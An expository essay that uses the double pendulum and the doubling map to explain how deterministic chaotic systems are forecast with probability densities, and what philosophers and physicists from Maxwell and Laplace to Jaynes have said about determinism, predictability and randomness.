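# Chaos, randomness and probability: why we use the language of chance for deterministic systems

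## What determinism, chaos and randomness each mean

A double pendulum is a rod that swings from a fixed pivot, with a second rod swinging from its lower end. It obeys Newton's laws of motion, which involve no chance, but nobody can predict its motion for long. Systems like this are called chaotic. Research on them grew rapidly after 1963, when the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a small model of a heated fluid whose motion never seemed to repeat and was very sensitive to its starting conditions. Scientists routinely describe chaotic systems with probabilities, but they disagree with philosophers and each other about what those probabilities are.

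Suppose someone raises both rods of a double pendulum until they stand almost straight up, and lets go. A program can compute the motion from the equations and four starting numbers, and a second run from the same numbers on the same machine repeats the first exactly. Calling the motion random is therefore false if it means that a simulation would need random input. But anyone who starts from a measurement can only give the pendulum's position in five seconds as a spread of probabilities, because a measurement always leaves a range of possible starting positions, and the pendulum soon turns a narrow range into a wide one. These two claims are compatible, though the words people use for this subject make that hard to see.

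### States and laws

The state of a system is the set of quantities that, together with the laws of motion, determines how it moves. For a double pendulum, these are two angles and two angular velocities, the rates at which the angles are changing. The angles alone are not enough, because the pendulum can pass through the same position on the way up or on the way down. Each possible state is a point in a four-dimensional space called the phase space, with one dimension for each quantity, and a motion is a path through it.

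A system is deterministic if its laws always give the same future to the same state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) calls this condition unique evolution. In *The Transcendental Character of Determinism*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1993) says that the system's equations have exactly one solution for the given starting conditions. In phase space, this means that a path never forks. The condition applies to a pendulum left to itself. A draught or a knock on the table can change the pendulum's motion without violating the condition, because the description of the state left out quantities that affect the motion. Quantum mechanics raises the separate question of whether real pendulums satisfy the condition exactly.

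A system is predictable, for a given forecaster over a given time, if that forecaster can work out its later state to within a stated tolerance. Deterministic systems vary greatly in how predictable they are, as the physicists Caprara and Vulpiani (2016) show with two examples in *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics*. One is a single pendulum. For small swings, an explicit formula gives its position at any time. For large swings there is no such simple formula, but a computer can calculate the position as precisely as anyone wants. The other example is a rule that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. Long forecasts fail for this rule, even though it is simple and deterministic.

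Forecasts fail because each step doubles any error along with the number itself. If the starting number is wrong by one ten-thousandth, the forecast is wrong by about a tenth after ten steps. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole part deletes the leading digit, so the forecaster loses one known digit at each step. Someone who knows twenty binary digits of the starting number knows nothing useful about the result after twenty steps.

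### Chaos and the forecast horizon

The doubling rule is chaotic. Chaos is bounded deterministic motion in which nearby states separate exponentially fast on average. A rule that multiplies a number by 1.1 at every step also magnifies errors exponentially, but it is not chaotic because the number grows without limit. The philosopher Robert Batterman argued that chaos needs folding as well as stretching, meaning that something must keep bringing the separating paths back into the same region. In the doubling rule, dropping the whole part does this. A frictionless double pendulum stays bounded because its angles can only go round a circle and its energy limits its speeds. Chaos has no single agreed definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several with known faults, but exponential separation within bounds is close to what they have in common.

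The size of the effect follows from one assumption, that a small error grows at a rate proportional to its present size. Write λ for the constant of proportion. Then

error(t) = error(0) × exp(λt).

Here "error" means the distance in phase space between the true state and the forecast state. The constant λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which nearby states separate. For the doubling rule, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

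The forecast horizon is the time after which the error exceeds a stated tolerance. To find it, set error(T) equal to the tolerance, divide both sides by error(0), and take logarithms:

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error).

Because the forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of the measurement precision, even large improvements in precision extend it only slightly. Suppose λ is 3 per second, an instrument reads the angles to a tenth of a degree, the speeds are known perfectly, and an error of ten degrees is tolerable. The horizon is then about 1.5 seconds. An instrument a thousand times more precise extends it to 3.8 seconds, and a further thousandfold improvement adds only another 2.3. Forecasting five seconds ahead would require knowing the starting angles to about three millionths of a degree.

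The formula uses an average rate of error growth and assumes that errors stay small. Atmanspacher, in *Determinism Is Ontic, Determinability Is Epistemic*, describes the Lyapunov exponent as essentially a time average of local rates. For a pendulum, these local rates differ widely. Gravity quickly widens a small difference between two poses when the rods are nearly upright, but the difference may grow slowly or even shrink for a while when they hang low. A forecast can therefore do better or worse than the formula suggests, depending on which parts of phase space the motion visits first.

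The restriction to small errors comes from the bounds on the motion. Two positions of a rod can never be more than 180 degrees apart, so exponential growth has to stop, and once it has stopped the formula no longer applies. This is why the exact definition of λ takes two limits in a fixed order:

λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (error(0) → 0) of (1/t) × ln(error(t) / error(0)).

The inner limit is taken first, so the initial error shrinks towards zero and the error stays small for the whole period t before t is allowed to grow. In the opposite order, the error would reach its maximum size and stay there while t kept increasing, so λ could not be positive for any bounded system, even a chaotic one.

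The forecast horizon for a pendulum can be extended as far as anyone likes by reducing the initial error, though the error soon has to be absurdly small. This may not be true of every deterministic system. The equations for fluids seem to have a fixed horizon that no reduction of the initial error can extend, according to the climate physicist Tim Palmer in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024). If so, the atmosphere is harder to forecast than the formula implies.

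### Determinism is not predictability

In the horizon formula, the exponent λ is a property of the pendulum and has the same value whether or not anyone is observing it. The initial error and the tolerance depend on the forecaster. Determinism, like λ, concerns only the pendulum.

Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty* recounts that until the nineteenth century, physicists tacitly assumed that approximate knowledge of the present gives approximate knowledge of the future. The motions of the planets supported this assumption. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell challenged it in an essay dated 11 February 1873, written for a Cambridge discussion club and printed in Campbell and Garnett's *The life of James Clerk Maxwell* (1882). He accepted the doctrine that "from the same antecedents follow the same consequents", but remarked that it is little use in a world where nothing ever happens twice. He observed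 that physicists rely instead on the maxim that similar antecedents have similar consequents. This maxim holds for the larger motions of the solar system, but fails for a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, or for gun-cotton, an explosive that can go off for reasons too slight to trace.

Maxwell's two maxims are determinism and the absence of sensitivity, and a chaotic system satisfies only the first. But his idea of instability differs from modern chaos. He thought instability occurred at isolated "singular points", with stable stretches between them, whereas in chaos nearby paths separate, on average, all along their length. His definition was also stricter than the modern one. He called a condition unstable when an infinitely small change can make a finite difference in a finite time. In a double pendulum, a smaller change takes longer to make a finite difference, and that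 time grows without limit as the change shrinks. Palmer's fluids would come closer to Maxwell's definition.

Some eminent philosophers later blurred the distinction between determinism and predictability. Karl Popper built prediction into his definition of "scientific determinism", which holds that one can predict any future state of any closed physical system. Caprara and Vulpiani call this a plain confusion. Popper was arguably free to define his own term, but under his definition a double pendulum would count against determinism merely because people cannot measure angles finely enough, even if each of its states can lead to only one future. Suppes finds a similar slip in A. J. Ayer, who wrote that if determinism is valid, someone who "knew enough about the past" could predict the future. For a chaotic system, knowing "enough" can require more decimal places than any instrument will ever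 supply.

In 1986 the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill treated predictability and determinism as if they were the same thing, in a Royal Society lecture for the three hundredth anniversary of Newton's *Principia*. In a passage that Caprara and Vulpiani reproduce, he first spoke of false generalisations about predictability, then apologised on behalf of his profession for "spreading ideas about the determinism of systems satisfying Newton's laws of motion" which later work had proved incorrect. Work on chaos since 1960 had shown that many Newtonian systems cannot be predicted far ahead, but not that the same state can have two futures. One of Lighthill's own examples, which Suppes describes, was a pendulum driven by a regular to-and-fro motion at slightly more than its natural period. Ordinary methods cannot predict its motion, although its equations are fully deterministic.

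Prediction can fail in a deterministic system even without measurement error. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules, one symbol at a time. Its starting configuration is exact because it consists of discrete symbols, and each step determines the next. Yet Suppes points to a well-known theorem that no general procedure can tell, for every machine and starting configuration, whether the machine will ever stop. Conversely, undetermined events can be predictable in aggregate. If each toss of a coin were undetermined, with even odds, one could still forecast with great confidence that a million tosses would give close to half a million heads.

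Determinism affects how far ahead a forecaster could predict in principle, though it doesn't guarantee what any actual forecaster can do. In a deterministic pendulum, a better measurement always allows a longer forecast, even if only slightly longer. If the pendulum's present state could lead to more than one future, then beyond some point no measurement of the present would help. Caprara and Vulpiani call determinism and predictability "completely unrelated", which therefore seems slightly too strong.

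### Three meanings of "random"

The word "random" causes at least as much trouble, because it has three common meanings and ordinary speech moves between them without notice.

Calling an outcome random can mean that an undetermined process produced it. In this sense, known as intrinsic randomness, the complete state and the laws allow more than one outcome, each with a probability. If the double pendulum's deterministic equations describe it completely, nothing it does is intrinsically random.

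Randomness can mean that someone cannot predict the outcome. Roulette wheels, dice and coins are common examples. Newtonian mechanics describes them well, as telescoper.blog's *A Little Bit of Chaos* (2009) points out, but people call them random because their motions are too complicated to predict accurately. This kind of randomness depends on the person. A face-down card is random to the player but not to a dealer who has peeked. The double pendulum is random to anyone trying to predict it beyond their own forecast horizon, and people with different instruments will have different horizons.

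Randomness can also mean that a series of outcomes lacks pattern. This is a property of the record, whatever produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* calls it product randomness, as distinct from the randomness of a process, and gives examples of each without the other. A thousand tosses of a fair coin are a chance process, but the result "at least one head" is hardly haphazard, because it is almost certain. A researcher might also sample people whose minute of birth ends in 7. That rule leaves nothing to chance, yet the sample may still show no pattern in the incomes she wants to study. Whether a double pendulum's motion appears random in this sense depends on what one records. A film of it shows smooth arcs, but a note every ten seconds of which side the lower rod is on may look like a list of coin tosses.

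### Probabilities, and what they might be

A forecaster's measurements of the pendulum narrow its state to a region of phase space rather than a single point, and some points in that region are more plausible than others. A probability density describes this by spreading a total probability of one over the possible states. Atmanspacher distinguishes the system's own state, which is a point moving along one path, from someone's knowledge of that state, which is a density moving as a bundle of paths. "It needs no dice" refers to the state itself, and "only a spread of probabilities" refers to the knowledge of it.

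It is harder to say what kind of probability the density contains. An epistemic probability expresses incomplete knowledge and does not imply that anything in the world is unsettled. If a coin has already landed under a cup, someone who has not looked can reasonably assign heads a probability of one half, even though the outcome is settled. A chance is a probability that belongs to the world and does not depend on what anyone knows. The usual candidate is the probability that a radioactive atom will decay within the next year.

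Two views about probability and two about the word "random" have serious support. One view of probability is that the probabilities in a chaotic forecast measure only what the forecaster does not know. The other is that the dynamics fix them, because the motion carries a wide range of starting densities to the same final probabilities, which makes those numbers more than opinion. Some people reserve the word "random" for undetermined events, so they would never apply it to a deterministic pendulum. Others use it wherever outcomes are unpredictable or lack pattern, whatever the underlying laws. Because the questions about probability and the word are separate, someone can consistently hold that the pendulum's probabilities reflect only ignorance and still call its motion random.

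## Forecasting a double pendulum with a probability density

People who disagree about what the pendulum's probabilities mean still calculate them the same way. They start with a probability density over its possible states and use the laws of motion to calculate how that density changes over time.

### Equations with no random term

The simplest model of a double pendulum has two equal point masses, m, on two weightless rods of equal length, L, and no friction. Let θ₁ be the angle of the inner rod, the one on the fixed pivot, and θ₂ that of the outer rod, both from the downward vertical, and let ω₁ and ω₂ be the rods' angular velocities. The kinetic energy is

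T = ½mL² × [2ω₁² + ω₂² + 2ω₁ω₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂)],

and the potential energy, counted from the hanging position, is

V = mgL × (3 − 2 cos θ₁ − cos θ₂),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The inner angle counts double in V because raising the inner rod lifts both masses. A standard procedure due to Lagrange turns these two energies into equations of motion:

2 dω₁/dt + cos(θ₁ − θ₂) dω₂/dt = −ω₂² sin(θ₁ − θ₂) − 2(g/L) sin θ₁

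cos(θ₁ − θ₂) dω₁/dt + dω₂/dt = ω₁² sin(θ₁ − θ₂) − (g/L) sin θ₂.

For any given state, everything in these equations is known except the two accelerations, dω₁/dt and dω₂/dt. Two linear equations in two unknowns have exactly one solution unless their determinant is zero. Here the determinant is 2 − cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), which is never less than 1. The state therefore always determines the accelerations, and so determines how it changes next.

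*The problem of stochastic system prediction in gait biomechanics applications* (Gavryushin, Meshchihin and Minkov, 2026) treats a walker's thigh and shank as a double pendulum. Unlike the equations above, its equations include a term for random disturbances, so one state can lead to many motions.

### How energy affects chaos

Without friction, the total energy T + V never changes. It is zero for a pendulum hanging at rest. Balancing the outer rod upright on a hanging inner rod takes 2mgL of energy, hanging the outer rod from an upright inner rod takes 4mgL, and standing both rods upright takes 6mgL. For masses of 1 kg and rods of 1 m, these come to about 20, 39 and 59 joules.

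The same pendulum can move regularly or chaotically, depending largely on its energy. In *Regular and chaotic phase space fraction in the double pendulum*, Cabrera, Leonel and Marti (2023) measured the fraction of states that move chaotically by simulating the 1 kg, 1 m pendulum at energies from 1 to 2,000 joules. At each energy they used a 100 by 100 grid of starting states, all with the outer rod passing through the vertical. They followed each state for 1,000 seconds alongside a close neighbour, which they moved back to its original distance every 2.5 seconds, and estimated the Lyapunov exponent from how fast the two separated. The estimates fell into two clusters, one near zero for regular motion and one clearly positive for chaotic motion. This made the two kinds of motion easy to separate, even though a finite run never gives an exponent of exactly zero.

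The share of chaotic motions was almost zero at the lowest energies and grew exponentially up to about 10.5 joules. From about 25 joules, chaotic motions took up nearly the whole grid, and above about 100 joules their share fell again. Motion is regular at low energies because small swings obey linear equations, which split the motion into two independent oscillations. At very high energies, gravity hardly matters and the pendulum's total angular momentum stays nearly constant, which keeps the motion regular.

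A release from the upright position, at 59 joules, falls well inside the chaotic range. A pendulum released near that position is very likely to move chaotically, but its energy alone doesn't guarantee it, because a few regular motions remain in this range. Haham and Kol (2026), in *Flip rate prediction in the double pendulum*, simulated pendulums at 5.3mgL, or about 52 joules, and found a small, separate group whose outer rods went over the top about three times as often as the average. These pendulums were in regular "islands" of phase space, surrounded by chaotic motion.

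### Instability is not the same as chaos

A single pendulum balanced on end also magnifies errors, although it is not chaotic. If it leans from the upright by a small angle φ, gravity gives it an angular acceleration of (g/L)φ, and the lean grows exponentially at a rate of √(g/L), which is 3.1 per second for a 1 m rod.

This is because the exponential growth doesn't last. Once a single pendulum has fallen, it repeats the same motion for ever. Two pendulums with slightly different starts have slightly different periods. The gap between them widens as they speed away from the top and narrows as they slow down on the next approach, so it grows by only a roughly fixed amount each cycle. This growth is proportional to time, which is far slower than exponential growth, so the Lyapunov exponent is zero.

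A double pendulum can move in more complicated ways than a single one. Vadai, Gingl and Mellár, in *Real-time demonstration of the main characteristics of chaos*, list at least three independent first-order equations among the necessary conditions for chaos. A single pendulum has two, one for its angle and one for its velocity, and its constant energy confines its state to a curve. A double pendulum has four, so constant energy still leaves a three-dimensional region in which paths can wind around each other without meeting.

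A second conserved quantity would remove most of that room. Haham and Kol cite proofs that there isn't one, but Szumiński and Kapitaniak (2025), in *Dynamics and non-integrability of the variable-length double pendulum*, write that a proof for the ordinary double pendulum is still missing. Simulations leave little doubt that no such quantity exists. When Cabrera and colleagues plotted a point each time the outer rod passed the vertical in one direction, chaotic motions filled whole areas of the plot. A second conserved quantity would have kept the points on curves.

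### Error growth at the top

Near the upright position, the double pendulum has two growth rates. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the small angles by which the inner and outer rods lean from the upright. For small leans and slow speeds, the equations of motion reduce to

2 d²φ₁/dt² + d²φ₂/dt² = 2(g/L) φ₁

d²φ₁/dt² + d²φ₂/dt² = (g/L) φ₂.

Now look for motions in which both leans grow as exp(αt). Writing s for α²L/g, these equations have such a solution only if (2s − 2)(s − 1) − s² = 0, which simplifies to s² − 4s + 2 = 0. Hence s = 2 ± √2, and the growth rates are

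α = √[(g/L)(2 ± √2)].

Haham and Kol derive a formula for any masses and lengths, and it gives the same result. For 1 m rods, the rates are about 5.8 and 2.4 per second. In the fast mode the rods lean in opposite directions, so the pendulum folds at its middle joint, while in the slow mode they lean to the same side.

Suppose someone tries to balance the pendulum exactly upright, lets go with both rods at rest, and is off by 0.0001 radian in the fast mode. That is about six thousandths of a degree. The error after a time t is

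error(t) = error(0) × cosh(αt),

which soon becomes half of error(0) × exp(αt). It reaches about 1 radian, or 57 degrees, after 1.7 seconds. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely delays this by only 1.2 seconds. An error of the same size purely in the slow mode would take 4.1 seconds to reach a radian, but real errors nearly always contain some of each. Nor can anyone remove the error altogether, since quantum mechanics limits how precisely a pendulum can be both upright and at rest.

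This linear estimate holds only near the top. At a lean of 1 radian, it overstates the pull of gravity by almost a fifth. It also assumes that the pendulum lingers near the upright position. A pendulum deliberately released one degree from upright in the fast mode falls away from the top in about 0.8 seconds. By then, an additional measurement error of 0.0001 radian has grown to only about 0.006 radian, and its later growth rate depends on how the pendulum moves as it falls.

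### Divergence in real pendulums

In 1992, Shinbrot and colleagues repeatedly released a double pendulum from large, nearly equal angles and found that the paths separated exponentially. They photographed the motion under a strobe light and measured the angles in each photograph by hand, according to Umar and Paley's *A Study in Chaos*.

Vadai and colleagues later built a pendulum to Shinbrot's plans, with aluminium rods of 27 and 21.5 centimetres, and fitted it with electronic sensors. They released it from rest eight times, from as close to the same position as possible. According to the University of Szeged's *Double pendulum* page, the inner rod started about ten degrees from upright and the outer rod half a degree from it. The eight motions were almost identical until the pendulum reached its first unstable position, where they separated. The team fitted an exponential curve to the distance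 between each pair of motions and found a positive growth rate for every pair.

The growth was far from steady, however. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth would be a straight line, but the measured curves dipped at the pendulum's unstable positions. Vadai and colleagues therefore suggested measuring growth rates between one unstable position and the next. They also took their positive rates as a demonstration of chaos, but this evidence is not quite enough. A single pendulum, which is not chaotic, would also give a positive rate over a short stretch near its top. Only the double pendulum's errors keep growing on average over many such stretches. Simulations can show this, but friction slows a real pendulum before anyone can measure a long-run average.

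Umar and Paley looked for the release angle at which the sensitivity begins. They let the outer rod hang straight down, released the inner rod from angles between 15 and 94 degrees, and filmed the motion at 240 frames a second. They recorded how fast the outer rod was turning on its fifth pass through the vertical. This speed changed smoothly with the release angle up to about 50 degrees, then scattered without any visible pattern at larger angles. In their simulation, chaos began at 48 to 50 degrees, with brief dips back towards regular motion near 53 to 56, 65 and 79 degrees.

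Their pendulum had different masses and lengths from the one Cabrera and colleagues simulated, so any comparison is rough. In the 1 kg, 1 m model, a pendulum released from 50 degrees has about 7 joules of energy. At that energy, the chaotic share is still growing from near zero as energy increases, and whether the motion is chaotic or regular depends heavily on the exact starting position.

### How a density moves

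Someone who has just balanced a pendulum doesn't know the size or direction of their error, but they can describe how plausible each error is by assigning a probability density ρ to the possible states. The laws of motion then move the density much as a current moves dye. Probability can leave a small region of phase space only by flowing across its boundary.

The mathematics is simplest if angular momenta replace the angular velocities:

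l₁ = mL² × [2ω₁ + ω₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂)] and l₂ = mL² × [ω₂ + ω₁ cos(θ₁ − θ₂)].

At any given pair of angles, each pair of velocities corresponds to exactly one pair of momenta, so this describes the same states in other coordinates. Write H for the total energy expressed in the angles and momenta. Each angle then changes at the rate ∂H/∂l, and each momentum at the rate −∂H/∂θ. The density obeys the Liouville equation,

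∂ρ/∂t = Σ [(∂H/∂θᵢ)(∂ρ/∂lᵢ) − (∂H/∂lᵢ)(∂ρ/∂θᵢ)],

where the sum runs over the two rods. It means that the density stays constant along each path. To find the density at some state five seconds from now, run the pendulum backwards for five seconds from that state and look up the starting density there. Determinism makes this possible, because only one earlier state leads to it.

The Liouville equation moves density around without smoothing it. An exactly known starting state therefore stays exactly known, and all the uncertainty in the forecast comes from the starting density. For the noisy leg of Gavryushin and colleagues, the corresponding equation is the Fokker–Planck equation. It has an extra term that spreads probability as heat spreads through metal, so the leg's later state would be uncertain even if its starting state were known exactly.

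The upright release gives an example we can solve by hand. Suppose the instrument's errors in the fast mode follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.0001 radian, centred on the upright position, and ignore the slow mode. As long as the linear estimate holds, the distribution remains a bell curve and only widens. Its standard deviation is about 0.0009 radian after half a second, 0.016 after one second and 0.29 after a second and a half.

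In this example the inner rod falls towards whichever side it started on, so we can forecast its fall from the curve that describes the instrument's small errors. A curve centred on the upright position gives a probability of 50% for each side. If the curve is centred one standard deviation to the right, about 84% of its area lies to the right of upright, so the probability that the rod falls to the right is about 84%.

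### Forecasting with an ensemble

Once the pendulum has fallen, nobody can solve the Liouville equation by hand, and solving it on a grid takes a lot of computation. With 100 grid points for each of the four quantities, the grid has 100 million cells, and the density soon develops detail finer than a cell. An ensemble is usually more practical.

The forecaster first draws perhaps 10,000 states from the starting density, so that more plausible states come up more often. A computer then integrates the equations of motion forward from each state in many small time steps. If the outer rod is on the left after five seconds in 6,200 of the 10,000 runs, the forecast probability for the left is 62%.

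The sampling error in such a forecast is about √[p(1 − p)/N], where p is the probability and N the number of runs. Here it is half a percentage point, and four times as many runs would halve it. More runs can't correct a bad starting density, though. If the forecaster has misjudged the instrument's accuracy, a larger ensemble only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong probability.

This method uses random numbers only to choose the starting states. The forecaster could instead use a regular grid of states, each weighted by its plausibility. Every run would still follow the deterministic equations.

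The starting density depends on what the forecaster knows. Haham and Kol used an ensemble that suits someone who knows only the pendulum's energy. For each run, they drew a pair of angles that the energy allowed, calculated the remaining kinetic energy, and divided it randomly between the rods. They drew the angles with a weight of √[2 − cos²(θ₁ − θ₂)] to spread the starting states evenly over the available volume of phase space. They followed 1,000 such pendulums for what would be nearly an hour with 1 m rods. Someone filming one particular pendulum would start from a much narrower density.

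### The doubling map

The doubling rule, which mathematicians call the doubling map, shows the spreading exactly, without any approximation. A number x can come from two earlier numbers, x/2 and x/2 + ½. The map stretches the neighbourhood of each to twice its length, which halves the density there. The density after one more step is therefore

ρ(x, t + 1) = ½ρ(x/2, t) + ½ρ(x/2 + ½, t).

Suppose that at the start all anyone knows is that the number lies between 0.1 and 0.2. The starting density then has a height of 10 over that interval, which makes the total probability 1. Applying the formula gives:

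| Steps | Where the density lies | Its height |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.6 and 0.8 to 1 | 1.25 |
| 4 | everywhere | 0.625 from 0.2 to 0.6, and 1.25 elsewhere |
| 14 | everywhere | within 0.04% of 1 |

Caprara and Vulpiani drew an ensemble of 100,000 random numbers between 0.1 and 0.2 and applied the map 14 times to each. Then they did the same with 100,000 numbers between 0.4 and 0.55. Both ensembles ended up spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, and nobody could have told from the final histograms which ensemble had started in which range.

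The even density is an invariant density, which means the motion leaves it unchanged. Putting ρ = 1 into the right-hand side of the formula gives ½ + ½ = 1. Halving the width of the starting interval delays the arrival of the even density by only one step, for the same reason that better measurements extend a forecast so little.

Some starting distributions never become even. The map sends 1/3 to 2/3 and 2/3 back to 1/3, so if we know only that the number is one of these two, with equal probability, the map also leaves that distribution unchanged. The result therefore requires a smooth starting density, which spreads probability over an interval without concentrating any of it on individual points.

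### Mixing when volume stays constant

The doubling map spreads densities by merging states. It sends both 0.2 and 0.7 to 0.4, for example. Two different states of the double pendulum always stay different, because its equations run backwards as well as forwards in time. A set of states also keeps exactly the same volume in phase space as it moves, a result known as Liouville's theorem.

The volume stays constant because the squeezing balances the stretching. In one second near the upright position, the fast mode stretches a small patch of states by a factor of about 330 in one direction and squeezes it by the same factor in another. Cabrera and colleagues note that the pendulum's four Lyapunov exponents, which measure the long-run rates of stretching and squeezing, are λ, 0, 0 and −λ, which add up to zero.

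The baker's map, a close relative of the doubling map, shows how a patch of constant volume can still seem to fill all the available space. It rolls a square of dough to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and puts the right half on top of the left. If the left half of the square starts out red, the red dough fills the bottom half after one step. After two steps, it forms two horizontal strips, each a quarter of the square's height, and after ten steps, it forms 512 strips, each about a thousandth of the height. The red area is still exactly half the square, but anyone who can see only details larger than a hundredth of the height will find every patch half red.

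This is called mixing. Motion is mixing if, for any two regions A and B of the available states, the fraction of the states starting in A that lie in B approaches B's share of the total volume as time goes on. Caprara and Vulpiani compare it to shaking a jar of 40% flour and 60% sugar until every teaspoonful has the same proportions as the jar. The comparison works well because the grains never dissolve, so under a strong enough microscope each point in the jar is still either flour or sugar.

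In the same way, the pendulum's density never becomes smooth in fine detail. The density at each state stays the same as that state moves, and reversing the motion would gather the threads back into the original patch. Only averages over regions of some minimum size approach steady values. A forecast concerns a region of that kind, such as all the states with the outer rod on the left, so for practical purposes we can treat the density as blurred.

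For a pendulum of known energy, the invariant density spreads probability evenly over the available volume, so a forecaster can use it even after entirely losing track of the pendulum. At the energy of an upright release, every pair of angles is available, and their probability density is proportional to the weight that Haham and Kol used for drawing angles. This density is about 1.4 times as high when the rods are at right angles as when they are in line. Because the pendulum is left–right symmetric, the outer rod has a 50% probability of being on the left.

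The double pendulum doesn't mix completely. Each state keeps its energy, so a density that covers a range of energies spreads out separately at each one. States in a regular island also never leave it. The invariant density therefore describes a long-range forecast well only if the starting density lies in the chaotic region, as nearly all of it does for an upright release. The evidence that the pendulum mixes even there comes from simulations, whereas we can prove that the doubling map mixes from its formula.

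### What a new measurement does

At finite resolution, the density spreads out as the pendulum moves, and a measurement can narrow it again. Suppose a camera shows the outer rod at about 30 degrees to the right of the downward vertical. The forecaster uses Bayes' rule to update the density, multiplying its value at each state by the probability of this reading if the pendulum were in that state, then dividing by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. In an ensemble, the runs that don't match the reading lose nearly all their weight, and the rest gain weight.

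The density can change abruptly in this way while the pendulum just keeps swinging. The reading also improves the forecaster's knowledge of the past, because the runs that match it started in only part of the original range of states.

The doubling map shows how little this may help predict the future. Suppose someone notes at each step whether the number is below one half. Each note gives one binary digit of the starting number, so after 20 notes they know the starting number to within a millionth. But if the density was even to begin with, the probability that the next number is below one half is still 50%.

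### Rounding errors and long simulations

A simulated pendulum follows the same path on every run, but this is not the exact path from the chosen starting state. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits and round off the rest at every step. The equations magnify these rounding errors just as they magnify measurement errors. At an average exponential growth rate of 3 per second, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ radian reaches a full radian after about 12 seconds.

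Computing the motion in finite time steps adds a further, often larger, error. Szumiński and Kapitaniak kept this error within a tolerance of 10⁻¹¹ and checked that the computed energy stayed constant. The energy check is sensible, but it can't detect an error that moves the pendulum to a different state of the same energy, and such an error keeps growing.

The problem is easiest to study in simple maps. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) examines the logistic map, which replaces x with 4x(1 − x) at each step. Its computed values stay reliable for about 3.3 steps per decimal digit of precision, or roughly 53 steps at 16 digits. Unusually, this map has an exact formula for the value after n steps, but using it gives practically the same limit, because the formula multiplies a rounded number by 2ⁿ and the error doubles with every extra step.

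The doubling map fails on a computer for a different reason. The computer stores each number with 53 significant binary digits. Doubling the number and dropping the whole part involves no rounding, so each computed path is exactly right for its starting number. But each step deletes the leading digit, and nothing replaces it at the other end. Caprara and Vulpiani stopped after 14 steps, when plenty of digits were left. If they had run 56 steps in this standard format, all 100,000 of their numbers would have been exactly 0, though the true density would have been almost perfectly even. The problem is the starting numbers. A computer stores only fractions whose denominator is a power of two, and for the doubling map all of those are special points like 1/3, whose paths are nothing like typical ones.

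Angelidis and colleagues avoid rounding by storing numbers as exact fractions. They apply this to the tent map, a relative of the doubling map, and convert each result into a value of the logistic map. The conversion adds a small rounding error, but this error never enters the next step. They describe the resulting horizon as unlimited, which is true when someone chooses the starting number. The method doesn't help with a real pendulum, because no instrument measures its starting angles exactly.

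Rounding hardly matters for short pendulum forecasts. Even if an error grew at the fast upright rate for five seconds, rounding at the sixteenth digit would produce an error of less than a thousandth of a radian. Measurement error would have ruined any single forecast long before then. Rounding matters even less in an ensemble, because it replaces one starting state with a nearby one that was just as plausible, so the proportions at the end barely change.

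Much longer runs need a different justification, because after a few minutes the computed path is unrelated to the exact path from the same start. For some chaotic systems, mathematicians have proved that a true path from a slightly different start stays close to the computed one throughout. The computed path then closely approximates a path the system could take, though not the one it would take from the chosen start. This result, called shadowing, holds indefinitely only under strict conditions, which a pendulum with both regular and chaotic motion doesn't meet.

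The statistics of long runs, such as how much time the outer rod spends on the left, are often accurate even when the individual computed path is wrong, but Angelidis and colleagues review several exceptions. Lorenz found that large time steps can create chaos that the original equations don't have, and that a computed path can settle into a repeating cycle when the true path never repeats. Boghosian and colleagues found errors in the statistics of a generalised version of the doubling map that remain however many digits the computer keeps.

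One check is therefore to repeat a long simulation with smaller steps, more digits or a different integration method and see whether the frequencies change. A better check is to compare them with a calculation that doesn't follow any paths. Haham and Kol did this for the double pendulum. Their simulated flip rates, averaged over the ensemble, were within about 1% of the rates they calculated from phase-space volumes.

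## The view that probability measures what we do not know

The simplest account of the pendulum's probabilities is that they describe what the forecaster knows. A 62% probability that the outer rod will be on the left in five seconds measures how strongly the available measurements favour the left, even though the pendulum's exact state already determines where the rod will be. On this view, people who call a pendulum or a roulette wheel random are describing the limits of their own knowledge, and someone with better measurements may rightly give a different probability.

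### Laplace's demon

The best-known statement of the view is in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, translated into English in 1902) by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Laplace held that every event, however trivial, follows from the laws of nature. He imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the situation of every object at one instant, and could analyse all this information. For this intellect, later nicknamed Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain", in the future or the past. Laplace thought that a molecule of air follows as definite a path as a planet, and that its path seems different only because we know less about it.

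Chaos doesn't refute this, because Laplace's demon starts from the exact state, so there is no initial error for the motion to magnify. Laplace didn't expect people to match the demon. He thought the human mind would "always remain infinitely removed" from it. The chemist Hans Primas points out in *Basic elements and problems of probability theory* that Laplace turned to probability because he knew nobody could measure the starting conditions perfectly.

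Laplace described probability as relative "in part to this ignorance, in part to our knowledge". One of his examples has three urns, A, B and C. One contains only black balls and the other two only white, and someone is about to draw a ball from C. A person who knows only this should give a probability of one third that the ball will be black. A person who has also looked into A and seen white balls should say one half, and a person who has looked into both A and B and seen only white can be certain that it will be black. The balls in C are the same throughout, and each person's answer is right given what that person knows.

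### Mistaking ignorance for a property of the world

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that people constantly mistake their own state of knowledge for a feature of nature. In *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990) he called this the mind projection fallacy. One form is to mistake something imagined for a real property, as when people call a process "random" as if randomness were a property like mass or length. The other is to take one's own ignorance as a sign that nature is indeterminate. Jaynes aimed the second criticism mainly at quantum mechanics, where it is still contentious, but it is much easier to defend for a pendulum whose equations are deterministic.

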